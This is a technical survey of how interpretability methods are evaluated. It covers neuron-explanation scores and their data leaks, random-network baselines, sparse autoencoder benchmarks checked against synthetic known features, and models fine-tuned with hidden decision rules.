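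They turned the example into two sanity checks. The first removes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds labels to make it too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Of 18 metrics, only five passed both checks: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

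AUROC failed because it can barely change when many of the correct labels are missing. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 10 pictures out of 1,000 that show a pet, and 5 of those pictures lose their label. The IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but the AUROC for detecting the label from the neuron's activity falls only to about 0.997, because the 5 mislabelled pictures are few among the 995 now counted as negative.

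Correlation passed on an ordinary sample of inputs but failed with the sampling that the OpenAI study used, which combines a neuron's top passages with random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, explain why. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron is active only on "2000". The simulation score used ten passages, five on which the neuron was most active and five random ones. The mistake will probably go unnoticed unless one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of this is about 0.5 per cent. (The real chance of catching the mistake is somewhat higher, since a passage about 2000 may also mention 2001.)

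Huang and colleagues then tested explanations on purpose-built examples. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes explanations with such scores as accounting for most of a neuron's behaviour. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether these words fitted the explanation.

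The average precision was 0.64, so the neurons were inactive on about a third of the words that should have activated them according to their explanations. For example, one neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The average recall was 0.50, and the average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. The explanations were therefore informative, but much less so than their simulation scores suggested.

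Across the 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. This shows that simulation scores can't identify the best explanations among those that score 0.8 or higher. It doesn't show that they are useless in general, because all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and correlations over such a narrow range are usually weak. Huang and colleagues also counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, whereas the simulation score depends mostly on strong activations, so some of the errors they found may be weak responses that the explanation was never meant to cover.

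The explanations are also often vague. More than 30 per cent of the OpenAI explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". A judge has to decide whether this includes pasta, so the score partly reflects how the judge interprets the explanation.

None of these scores measures whether the network uses the neuron in the way the explanation suggests. Huang and colleagues tested this on groups of neurons with explanations about the same concept, such as locations. They gave the network a prompt like "The capital of Canada is" and replaced the neurons' activations with those from a prompt about another country. If the network uses these neurons to represent the location, its answer should change to the other country's capital. On most tasks, replacing the neurons with the highest explanation scores had about as much effect as replacing random ones.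 Replacing neurons chosen because their activations closely matched the relevant words had a much larger effect. So the network did depend on some neurons for these concepts, but the explanation scores were a poor way to find them.

No one knows the correct explanation of a real neuron, so there is nothing to compare a written explanation with. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using more than 2,000 constructed functions with known descriptions. One returns a high number for words related to plants. Another returns the capital of any country, except those in one region, for which it returns "undefined". Language models had to describe each function from its outputs. The best system chose its own inputs and revised its hypotheses, but it still failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. The descriptions tended to capture the general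 behaviour and miss local details, such as the exception for one region.

The 48 per cent figure is not an estimate for neurons, because most of the functions do arithmetic or rearrange letters. *FIND* also tests the systems that write explanations, not the scores given to those explanations. But a score based on ten passages would be unlikely to reveal that an explanation had missed an exception.

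### Explanations of a random network

Even an accurate explanation doesn't show that the network learned what it describes. Heap and colleagues tested this with a null baseline. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same with three versions that had random weights:

- one with the weights the model had before any training;
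- one in which they replaced every trained weight with random noise, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix;
- one in which they did this but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the start and end of the network.

As a control, the researchers also fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding. The word "papers" then had a different embedding every time it appeared, so the activations contained no consistent trace of it. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and used a version of Llama-3.1-70B to write and judge the explanations.

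In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the noise control scored near chance. The results were similar when Heap and colleagues trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much data and when they varied the dictionary size. The "papers" latent came from the fourth layer of an untrained network.

The overlap isn't equally close at every size. In small models such as Pythia-70M, the random networks had relatively low explanation scores, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier result from Anthropic, where researchers found that explanation scores separated trained from random networks well when the networks had only one layer. It is a bit awkward for the general claim, but also not much comfort, since the scores are least able to tell the difference in the larger models that people most want to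 explain. (Even for the 70-million-parameter model, Heap and colleagues describe the full curves as similar.)

They also found a simple measure that does separate the networks. For each latent, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. The token entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t.$$

With base-2 logarithms, a latent active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits.

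| Network | Explanation scores in the largest model | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | About the same | Usually lowest |
| Trained, with noise for words | Near chance | High throughout |

Latents in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, which makes them easy to explain. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different words and still had accurate explanations. Entropy alone would be a bad measure of quality because the noise control also has high entropy. It has to be combined with the explanation score for each latent, since averaging over the whole autoencoder hides which latents score high on both.

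In reply to their own result, Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still preserves real structure in its input, as BERT with random weights did for film reviews. The autoencoder can therefore find a direction for "papers", and "the word 'papers'" is a correct explanation of it. In small experiments, passing word vectors through a random network even made them easier to write as a sum of a few directions.

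This reply seems right, and it limits what the experiment shows. The judge scored near chance on the noise control, so it wasn't giving high scores to meaningless latents. The explanation scores may have measured the accuracy of the explanations quite well in both networks. But a high average score doesn't show that the autoencoder has found something the network learned.

Metrics that use labelled concepts do better on this test. In *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B at layer 10. One metric, sparse probing, trains a classifier on only the few latents that best distinguish, for example, positive from negative reviews. Another measures whether removing a few latents can stop a profession classifier from relying on gender. Scores on both metrics were clearly higher for the trained network,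 while the explanation scores, which came from detection instead of fuzzing, were only slightly higher.

Some of the gap in sparse probing comes from the networks rather than the autoencoders. A classifier given all of a layer's activations was right 94 per cent of the time on the trained network and 84 per cent on the random one.

The random network got the higher score on one supervised metric, which removes the latents associated with one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the classifiers start with lower accuracy on the random network, which makes changes in accuracy hard to compare. Using labelled concepts therefore helps, but doesn't guarantee that a metric will pass the random-network test.

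### Scoring without reading the explanation

Heap and colleagues kept the scoring procedure and changed the network. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, kept the network and tested how high a rule could score without using the explanation or the text.

The main data came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of latents and their scores. Chen took 500 random latents from an autoencoder for GPT-2 small and 1,001 fuzzing runs in which language models had judged the explanations. A typical run had 20 positive items and 5 negative ones.

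The software that builds these items marks tokens differently in positive and negative items. In a positive item, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the highest in the passage. In a negative item no token is active, so the software marks as many tokens as are active in the average positive item, rounded up. This average includes weakly active tokens, which aren't marked in the positive items, so the negatives have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

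For example, suppose every positive passage for the "papers" latent has three active tokens: "papers" itself and two neighbours with weak activations. Each positive item then has one mark and each negative item has three. Someone who couldn't read English could get every item right by answering no whenever there are three marks.

Across the 1,001 runs, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. (The runs don't record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them. Rerunning the scoring software gave identical marks and also reproduced the stored order of the items in every run.)

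The comparison is slightly unfair because Chen's rule uses the number of marks on the negative items, which the language models are not given. Chen also tried a rule that uses only the marks in a run, without information about which items are negative. It answers yes if an item has fewer marks than the item with the most marks in the run. This rule scored 0.905, but Chen chose it after looking at the data. On 500 new latents, with the rule fixed in advance, it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs from a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the rule scored 0.837 and the language models 0.794, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

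Simulation data have similar leaks. Neuronpedia's passages for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so 91.3 per cent of the active ones peak at the ninth token. Predicting an activation of 1 at that token and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.732. OpenAI's released files list each neuron's five most active passages first. For 400 of these neurons, predicting 1 throughout those five passages and 0 throughout the rest gives a correlation of 0.227, whereas GPT-4's predictions from the explanations averaged only 0.160. GPT-4 couldn't have used this leak because it didn't see the order, but the comparison shows that knowing only which passages are most active is enough to exceed 0.160.

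A judge that ignores its input can score well if the test items are unbalanced. *SAEBench* tests each explanation on ten random passages and four on which the latent is active. If its score is the share of correct answers, a judge that always answered no would get about 71 per cent.

### Do the judges use the leaks?

To test whether the language models had exploited the leak, Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that the negatives had the same pattern of marks as the positives. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the two main judges, scored 0.861 when Chen reran it on the original items, and its score on the rebuilt items differed by only 0.001, so it evidently hadn't been relying on the marks.

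The other main judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied on the position of the marks, since it accepted positive items 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. Those items may also have been harder, but Llama's acceptance rate for the same kind of item was only about 4 points lower.

Chen concludes that the level of a score on these data is weak evidence about the explanation. This is fair for the original items, since a rule that doesn't use the explanation scores higher. But the results on the rebuilt items seem to support the Llama judge, which still scored about 0.86 when no rule based on marks could beat chance. A judge could still work from the text alone, because Chen's judges saw five items at a time and might have noticed that the same word was marked in most of them. Giving the judge a different latent's explanation would test this directly.

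Chen did run that test for simulation. For 49 of the latents, Chen cut new 64-token passages from ordinary web text, placing the strongest activation at random so that its position could not be predicted. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. With Llama-3.1-8B as the simulator, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019. The rule that always picks the middle token scored 0.003.

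This is good evidence that an explanation score can measure something about the explanation. It also shows how much the score depends on the passages. On Neuronpedia's original passages, Jev's average for the same latents was 0.478. When Chen varied the length and the centring of the passages separately, only the length mattered much, which suggests that the leak doesn't explain most of the difference. Shortening the passages from 64 tokens to 17 raised the score by 0.084, with the same latents and the same explanations. Equally good explanations could therefore score 0.45 in one study and 0.35 in another.

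Researchers mostly use these scores for comparisons, such as deciding which of two autoencoders has more interpretable latents. A leak that raises all scores equally would not change such rankings, and Chen didn't find that the leaks changed them. Jev ranked the 49 latents fairly similarly on the original and new passages, with a rank correlation of 0.732. Chen also tested two autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B whose published fuzzing scores differed by 0.03. Removing the leak changed the difference between their scores by only 0.004.

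These results don't show that the published rankings are wrong, but they are weak evidence that the rankings are right. In the second test, the Llama judge didn't reproduce the published ranking with or without the leak. Chen also planted a leak in the new passages to check whether the test on the 49 latents would detect a damaged ranking. The test never detected any damage, but the planted leak had hardly changed the ranking, so the test's sensitivity is still unknown.

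Small score differences between autoencoders are doubtful for other reasons too. Chen cites a 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues in which the settings of the scoring software affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did, and fuzzing was the least stable metric. In another study Chen cites, autoencoders with random directions scored close to trained ones. Chen recommends that researchers report, next to every explanation score, the best score a rule can get without the explanation. Readers could then at least see how far a score like 0.84 exceeds that baseline.

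## Sparse autoencoder benchmarks tested on known features

Explanation scores are one way to compare sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* combines eight metrics, which Karvonen and colleagues applied to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Ideally, a metric would compare an autoencoder's latents with the network's real features, but nobody has a list of those. Several studies from 2026 therefore use synthetic activations, which the researchers built from features they invented.

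### What the training rewards

A sparse autoencoder's encoder turns a layer's activations $h$ into latent activations $z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}})$, where $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Its decoder reconstructs $h$ as $\hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one latent's direction. The autoencoder is trained to make $\hat h$ accurate with as little latent activity as possible.

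This objective doesn't refer to the network's real features, and it sometimes favours the wrong ones. For example, every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder with separate latents for "pig" and "mammal" must activate both to represent a pig. If it instead learns "pig" and "mammal other than a pig", it needs to activate only one. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reproduce every activation perfectly with a single active latent and still explain nothing.

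Newer designs mostly differ in how they keep latents inactive. TopK keeps only the $k$ most active latents for each input, while BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ across a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct the activations several times, first with a small part of the dictionary and then with larger parts. L0 is the average number of active latents per input.

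### The eight metrics

Five of the metrics in *SAEBench* need only a sentence each:

- **Loss recovered** measures how well the model still predicts text when $\hat h$ replaces $h$.
- **Automated interpretability** is an explanation score based on detection.
- **Feature absorption** measures how often a latent for a general concept fails on particular examples because a more specific latent has taken them over, as with the pig.
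- **Unlearning** measures whether pushing some latents to negative values removes a model's knowledge of biology but not of other subjects.
- **RAVEL** measures whether replacing some latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French.

Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a probe trained on only the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between two classes of text, such as French and non-French. The original version uses five datasets, and a later one, sae-probes, uses 113.

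Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. For example, researchers train it to recognise doctors using data in which all the doctors are men and everyone else is a woman, so it can succeed by detecting either profession or gender. They then zero the $N$ latents most associated with gender and test the probe on people for whom gender and profession are unrelated. The score is

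$$\mathrm{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}}-A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy on this test. If the biased probe is right 65 per cent of the time, an unbiased one 95 per cent, and the biased one 80 per cent after the ablation, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several classes, such as four professions. Researchers zero the $N$ latents that matter most to one probe and compare its drop in accuracy with the average drop for the other probes. If the nurse probe's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points and the other three fall by an average of 2, the score is 0.18.

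Karvonen and colleagues designed SCR and TPP as stricter tests than steering. Amplifying a few of the many latents involved in a concept can change a model's behaviour, but removing the concept requires finding and zeroing all of them.

### A model with 16,384 known directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a synthetic stand-in for a layer. It has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a space of 768 dimensions. The program draws an activation as follows:

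1. It decides at random which features are active. The base probabilities range from 40 per cent for the most common feature to 0.05 per cent for the rarest, and some features tend to occur together.
2. It applies a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of four siblings can be active. "Dog" and "bird", for example, could both be children of "animal".
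3. It gives each active feature $i$ a random strength $c_i$, typically 4 or 5.
4. It adds up the directions $d_i$ of the active features, weighted by strength, plus a constant: $a=\sum_i c_i d_i+b$.

About 34 features are active at a time. The autoencoder receives only the sums $a$ and must recover the directions from them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a dictionary of 4,096 latents, which is smaller than the number of features, because the same is presumably true of dictionaries for real models.

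They score recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the best total match, and averages the similarity of their directions:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{4096}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\lvert w_j\cdot d_i\rvert,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and all directions have length 1. The second score uses each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and averages the detectors' F1 scores. MCC therefore tests the decoder's directions, while F1 mainly tests when the encoder activates each latent.

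Matryoshka autoencoders had the highest F1, about 0.88, whereas ordinary probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. The labels helped the probes, but their success shows that the features were linearly decodable, so missing information can't explain the autoencoders' errors. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their latents one after another, reproduced the activations best but did poorly on both recovery scores.

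The synthetic data are in some ways too easy because they are sums of fixed directions, as a sparse autoencoder assumes. The features of a real network may not all fit this assumption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum test.

### Three metrics against the right answers

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used this model to test metrics from *SAEBench*, which Chanin co-authored. The test covered 35 autoencoders, with five designs each trained at seven L0 levels from 15 to 45. Chanin added three damaged controls, two with random weights and one with shuffled decoder directions. Chanin also added a perfect oracle whose latents are the 4,096 most frequent true features, so its MCC and F1 are both 1.

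The original metrics need concepts such as professions, which Chanin replaced with known features. A sparse probing task might be to detect feature 1,347, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". For TPP, four sibling features replaced four professions, and for SCR, two features from different trees replaced profession and gender. Chanin left out explanation scores and RAVEL because they need real text or a real language model.

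The table shows the rank correlations between some of the benchmark scores and the two measures of recovery across the 35 trained autoencoders:

| Metric | With MCC | With F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing for single features, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents zeroed | +0.60 | −0.49 |
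| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, with a correlation with MCC of between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features that the dictionary had room for. But its scores were already near the ceiling with 16 latents, where almost every trained autoencoder detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The metric can therefore identify bad dictionaries but can do little to rank good ones.

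TPP had almost no correlation with MCC at 10 latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, although Karvonen and colleagues mainly reported results for 20. It correlated better with MCC on features outside the 4,096 most frequent, which was meant to be a negative control.

Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1, which may be too generous. As L0 rises, MCC tends to rise or level off, while F1 falls in four of the five designs. A metric that simply rose with the number of active latents would therefore tend to correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1, as TPP does with 500 latents zeroed. Karvonen and colleagues had already noticed that TPP favours unusually high L0.

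SCR had the opposite problem. Its correlation with MCC was fairly high at 10 latents but strongly negative at 500. Even at 10, the perfect oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. This may be because a perfect dictionary represents the spurious feature with only one or two latents, so zeroing ten also removes several that should have stayed. Zeroing ten may remove fewer of these from a worse dictionary, which spreads the feature over many latents. If so, SCR penalises the separation it was designed to reward whenever more latents are zeroed than necessary.

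If so, the −0.64 would also overstate the problem for real models, because zeroing 500 latents removes 12 per cent of a dictionary of 4,096 but less than 1 per cent of one with 65,000.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both TPP and SCR. The case against SCR at 10 latents is less clear than the case against TPP, since its correlation with MCC was close to that of sparse probing with one latent. Across three variants of the synthetic model, this correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, which Chanin considers a serious failure. But each variant had only five trained autoencoders, and with five items even a rank correlation of 0.90 is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the oracle's low score is better evidence against SCR.

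### The same metrics on a real model

Chanin also tested the metrics on autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, where the true features are unknown but a metric can still fail some basic checks. The simplest was to run each benchmark five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. From the spread of the results, Chanin calculated how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be before a single run of each is enough to tell them apart:

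| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The average TPP score with 10 latents was 0.025, and the smallest reliable difference under Chanin's formula is about 0.04. A single run could therefore hardly distinguish a typical autoencoder from one that scores zero.

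Chanin also followed four autoencoders through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 50 or more latents zeroed, TPP fell during training in all four. SCR with 10 latents fell in the two BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin takes this to imply that untrained autoencoders score better than trained ones on these metrics, but the trends exclude the first 100 million tokens, so they compare partly trained autoencoders with fully trained ones. The check also assumes that longer training brings the latents closer to the network's features, and the improvement in reconstruction during training doesn't establish that.

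The metrics were also poor at distinguishing similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably told the variants apart: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sae-probes and one part of RAVEL. Convergent validity was low too. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for autoencoders with very different designs, but 0.08 for the similar variants. The second figure matters more in practice because researchers usually propose small improvements to existing designs.

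The damaged controls complicate the recommendation to drop SCR and TPP. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder, so that each latent was active on the same inputs as before but had another latent's direction. A second control had random weights and the same L0:

| Autoencoder | Sparse probing | Explanation score | TPP | SCR | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
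| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing and explanation scores didn't detect the shuffled decoder because they use only the encoder. SCR and RAVEL detected it easily. TPP also fell, but its score for the intact autoencoder was noisy. Sparse probing may therefore be the best metric for whether the latents respond to the right inputs, but it provides no evidence about their directions, which researchers use to steer models. The random autoencoder scored 0.744 on sparse probing, so a sparse probing score means little without a null baseline.

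### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Reconstruction scores were the most stable in Chanin's audit, and researchers have traditionally used them to judge new designs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs well has found the right features. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its size and sparsity matched the data.

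In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more frequent than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Explained variance therefore didn't show which design recovered the most features.

The autoencoders recovered almost only the most frequent features. With the probabilities that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 8 per cent of features account for a little over half of the times any feature is active, so finding them is more useful than the low percentage suggests. The rarest features appear only about once in 300,000 activations.

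In the other version, all the features were equally frequent, so rarity can't explain the results. The same three designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. But TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because it fixes the number of active latents for every input, which limits the other solutions that training can reach.

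The conclusion about reconstruction seems sound, but the ranking of designs may not hold for other data. On *SynthSAEBench*, for instance, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best of the designs tested, but plain TopK was not among them.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at or near random values. One baseline had a frozen random decoder and another a frozen random encoder. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction was trained but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

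The baseline and the fully trained autoencoder scored similarly on the main comparisons. On interpretability, the baseline scored 0.87 and the autoencoder 0.90. On sparse probing they scored 0.69 and 0.72, and on causal editing, measured by RAVEL, 0.73 and 0.72. If the metrics reliably detected learned features, the gaps should be much larger.

But the soft-frozen decoder, which came closest overall, isn't very random. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that was originally perpendicular to it, so training can still move each latent a long way towards a real feature. Fully freezing the decoder lowered BatchTopK's causal editing score from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, and JumpReLU's explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58.

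Sparse probing scores did not fall in this way. In one comparison, BatchTopK scored 0.70 with or without a frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance. Another explanation, suggested by Chanin's shuffled decoder, is that sparse probing uses only the encoder, which was still trained. The frozen encoder is the better null baseline for this metric. It scored 0.65, about what Karvonen and colleagues got by probing the same number of raw activations without an autoencoder.

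The gap between 0.65 and 0.70 is small, so the criticism of sparse probing still has some merit. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

### Whether MCC is a sound yardstick

Chanin's results about sparse probing, TPP and SCR depend on MCC, which might be misleading. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested several recovery scores on encoders of known quality. One was a null encoder that ignored its input and produced random numbers, yet it scored an MCC of 0.83 out of 1 when it had one output for every two samples.

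The high score comes from the matching step, which picks the largest of the small correlations that random outputs have with the true factors by chance. With $m$ outputs and $n$ samples, the expected score is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$ or higher, so it falls with more samples and rises with more outputs. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once there is more than about one output for every ten samples.

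They used a version of MCC that correlates activations across samples, whereas *SynthSAEBench* compares directions, so their threshold doesn't apply directly. In a similar calculation that replaces the samples with 768 dimensions, a random latent's best match among 16,384 true directions should have a cosine of about 0.16. The trained autoencoders in Chanin's audit scored between 0.56 and 0.79, far too high for chance matches to explain.

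Joshi and colleagues also found that when the true factors were strongly correlated, MCC approached 1 even for an encoder that mixed them together. This fault shouldn't affect the *SynthSAEBench* version of MCC in the same way, because features that are often active together still have separate directions.

The other fault, that MCC scores only the matched pairs, does carry over. It let an encoder that had kept one factor out of ten get a perfect score. On *SynthSAEBench*, a dictionary of 4,096 rare features would get the same perfect MCC as one containing the 4,096 most common. Korznikov and colleagues avoid this by starting from each true feature and finding its nearest latent, so that omissions count. MCC is therefore a reasonable measure of whether an autoencoder's directions are real features, but not of how many features it has missed.

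### Concepts that people have labelled

Human judgment is another possible yardstick. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and used photographs in which people had already labelled objects or details such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They compute a matching score by finding up to three latents that together are active on the same pictures a label applies to.

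A latent matched to "striped belly" might instead respond to something that often appears with striped bellies, such as the bird's habitat. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one detail. If the belly changes from solid to striped, the latents matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. Their second score measures how consistently this happens.

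The CLIP experiments compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. Both of the paper's own scores fell clearly for the two controls, and the picture-pair score dropped almost to zero. Three existing scores did worse. The first, which measures how similar the images that most activate a latent are, hardly changed. The second separated the conditions on a set of everyday scenes but not on the bird photographs. The third, which measures whether similar images stay close together, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

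The picture pairs also revealed a problem that the matching score did not. For TopK autoencoders on the bird photographs, the matching score rose as the dictionary grew from 128 to 2,048 latents, but the picture-pair score peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries probably contained more latents that happened to match a label without responding to the labeled detail.

These scores measure agreement with concepts that people chose to label. An autoencoder could score poorly because it has found real features of the network that nobody thought to label. Changing a picture shows what a latent responds to, but not whether the network uses it.

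### Interpretability and steering

One practical test is whether a latent can steer the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders of five designs on three language models. They measured interpretability with the explanation score from *SAEBench*. To test steering, they added a latent's direction to the activations while the model generated text. Another model then judged whether the text contained the intended concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

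The interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, meaning that the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of all possible pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and slightly negative among those with more than 500 active latents.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering considerably, but the improvement's correlation with interpretability was −0.069, indistinguishable from zero. Their conclusion that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the most effective latents doesn't quite follow, because they correlated interpretability with the percentage improvement, not with the steering score after selection. Interpretable autoencoders could improve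 no more than others and still steer better because they started from a higher score.

One would expect a weak correlation from Chanin's shuffled decoder, because the explanation score depends only on when a latent is active, while steering depends on its direction. An autoencoder's latents can be active at the right times but have the wrong directions.

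## Decision rules planted by fine-tuning

The synthetic activations in *SynthSAEBench* come with a list of the correct features, but no model uses those features to produce an output. Researchers can also plant a rule that controls a language model's answers, then test whether an interpretability tool helps someone predict those answers. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this with 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each fine-tuned to follow a hidden rule.

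### A rule and its fields

Each model answers one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates a policy. The prompt describes the case with 10 fields, five binary and five numeric.

The rule is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines what comes next. Zhong and colleagues pick between one and four fields at random and build a tree in which every path asks about all of them. They then put "yes" or "no" at the end of each path at random, keeping the two answers roughly balanced. A tree with two fields might look like this:

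```
Is the car used or new?
├── Used: does it cost $52,500 or less?
│   ├── Yes → buy
│   └── No  → don't buy
└── New: does it cost $52,500 or less?
    ├── Yes → don't buy
    └── No  → buy
```

A model with this rule should answer no when given a new black BMW from 2020 with 300 horsepower, leather seats and a price of $50,000. The prompt mentions all ten fields, but a valid measure of what the answer depends on would give high scores to the car's condition and price and low scores to the other eight.

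Random answers can make a tree simpler than it looks. If both branches above led to buying the cheaper cars, the car's condition would no longer matter. Only two of the six ways to place two yeses and two noes on this tree make both fields matter. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the car models and found that a single field could reproduce 10 of the 20 two-field rules and 2 of the 20 three-field ones. This makes the benchmark easier than the number of fields suggests, but it doesn't favour one tool over another, since all are tested on the same rules.

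Zhong and colleagues train each model on 100,000 examples, phrased in about 1,000 different ways, and keep it only if it follows the rule more than 95 per cent of the time in a format it hasn't seen. Because this training puts the rule in the weights, the prompt contains only the details of the car. If the prompt stated the rule, which would take much less work, a tool could recover the rule by detecting the prompt's words in the activations, just as a probe can detect a secret bit that the prompt states.

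Zhong and colleagues know which answers the rule requires but not how the weights produce them, and they don't claim that the models contain explicit trees. *Pando* can therefore test whether a tool identifies the fields that matter, but not whether it identifies the layer that holds the rule.

### What the tools added

The test uses 100 new inputs for each fine-tuned model. GPT-5.1 receives 10 of them with the fine-tuned model's answers, plus one tool's output on the same 10, and writes a hypothesis about the rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the hypothesized rule to the other 90. In the baseline condition, GPT-5.1 receives only the 10 inputs and answers.

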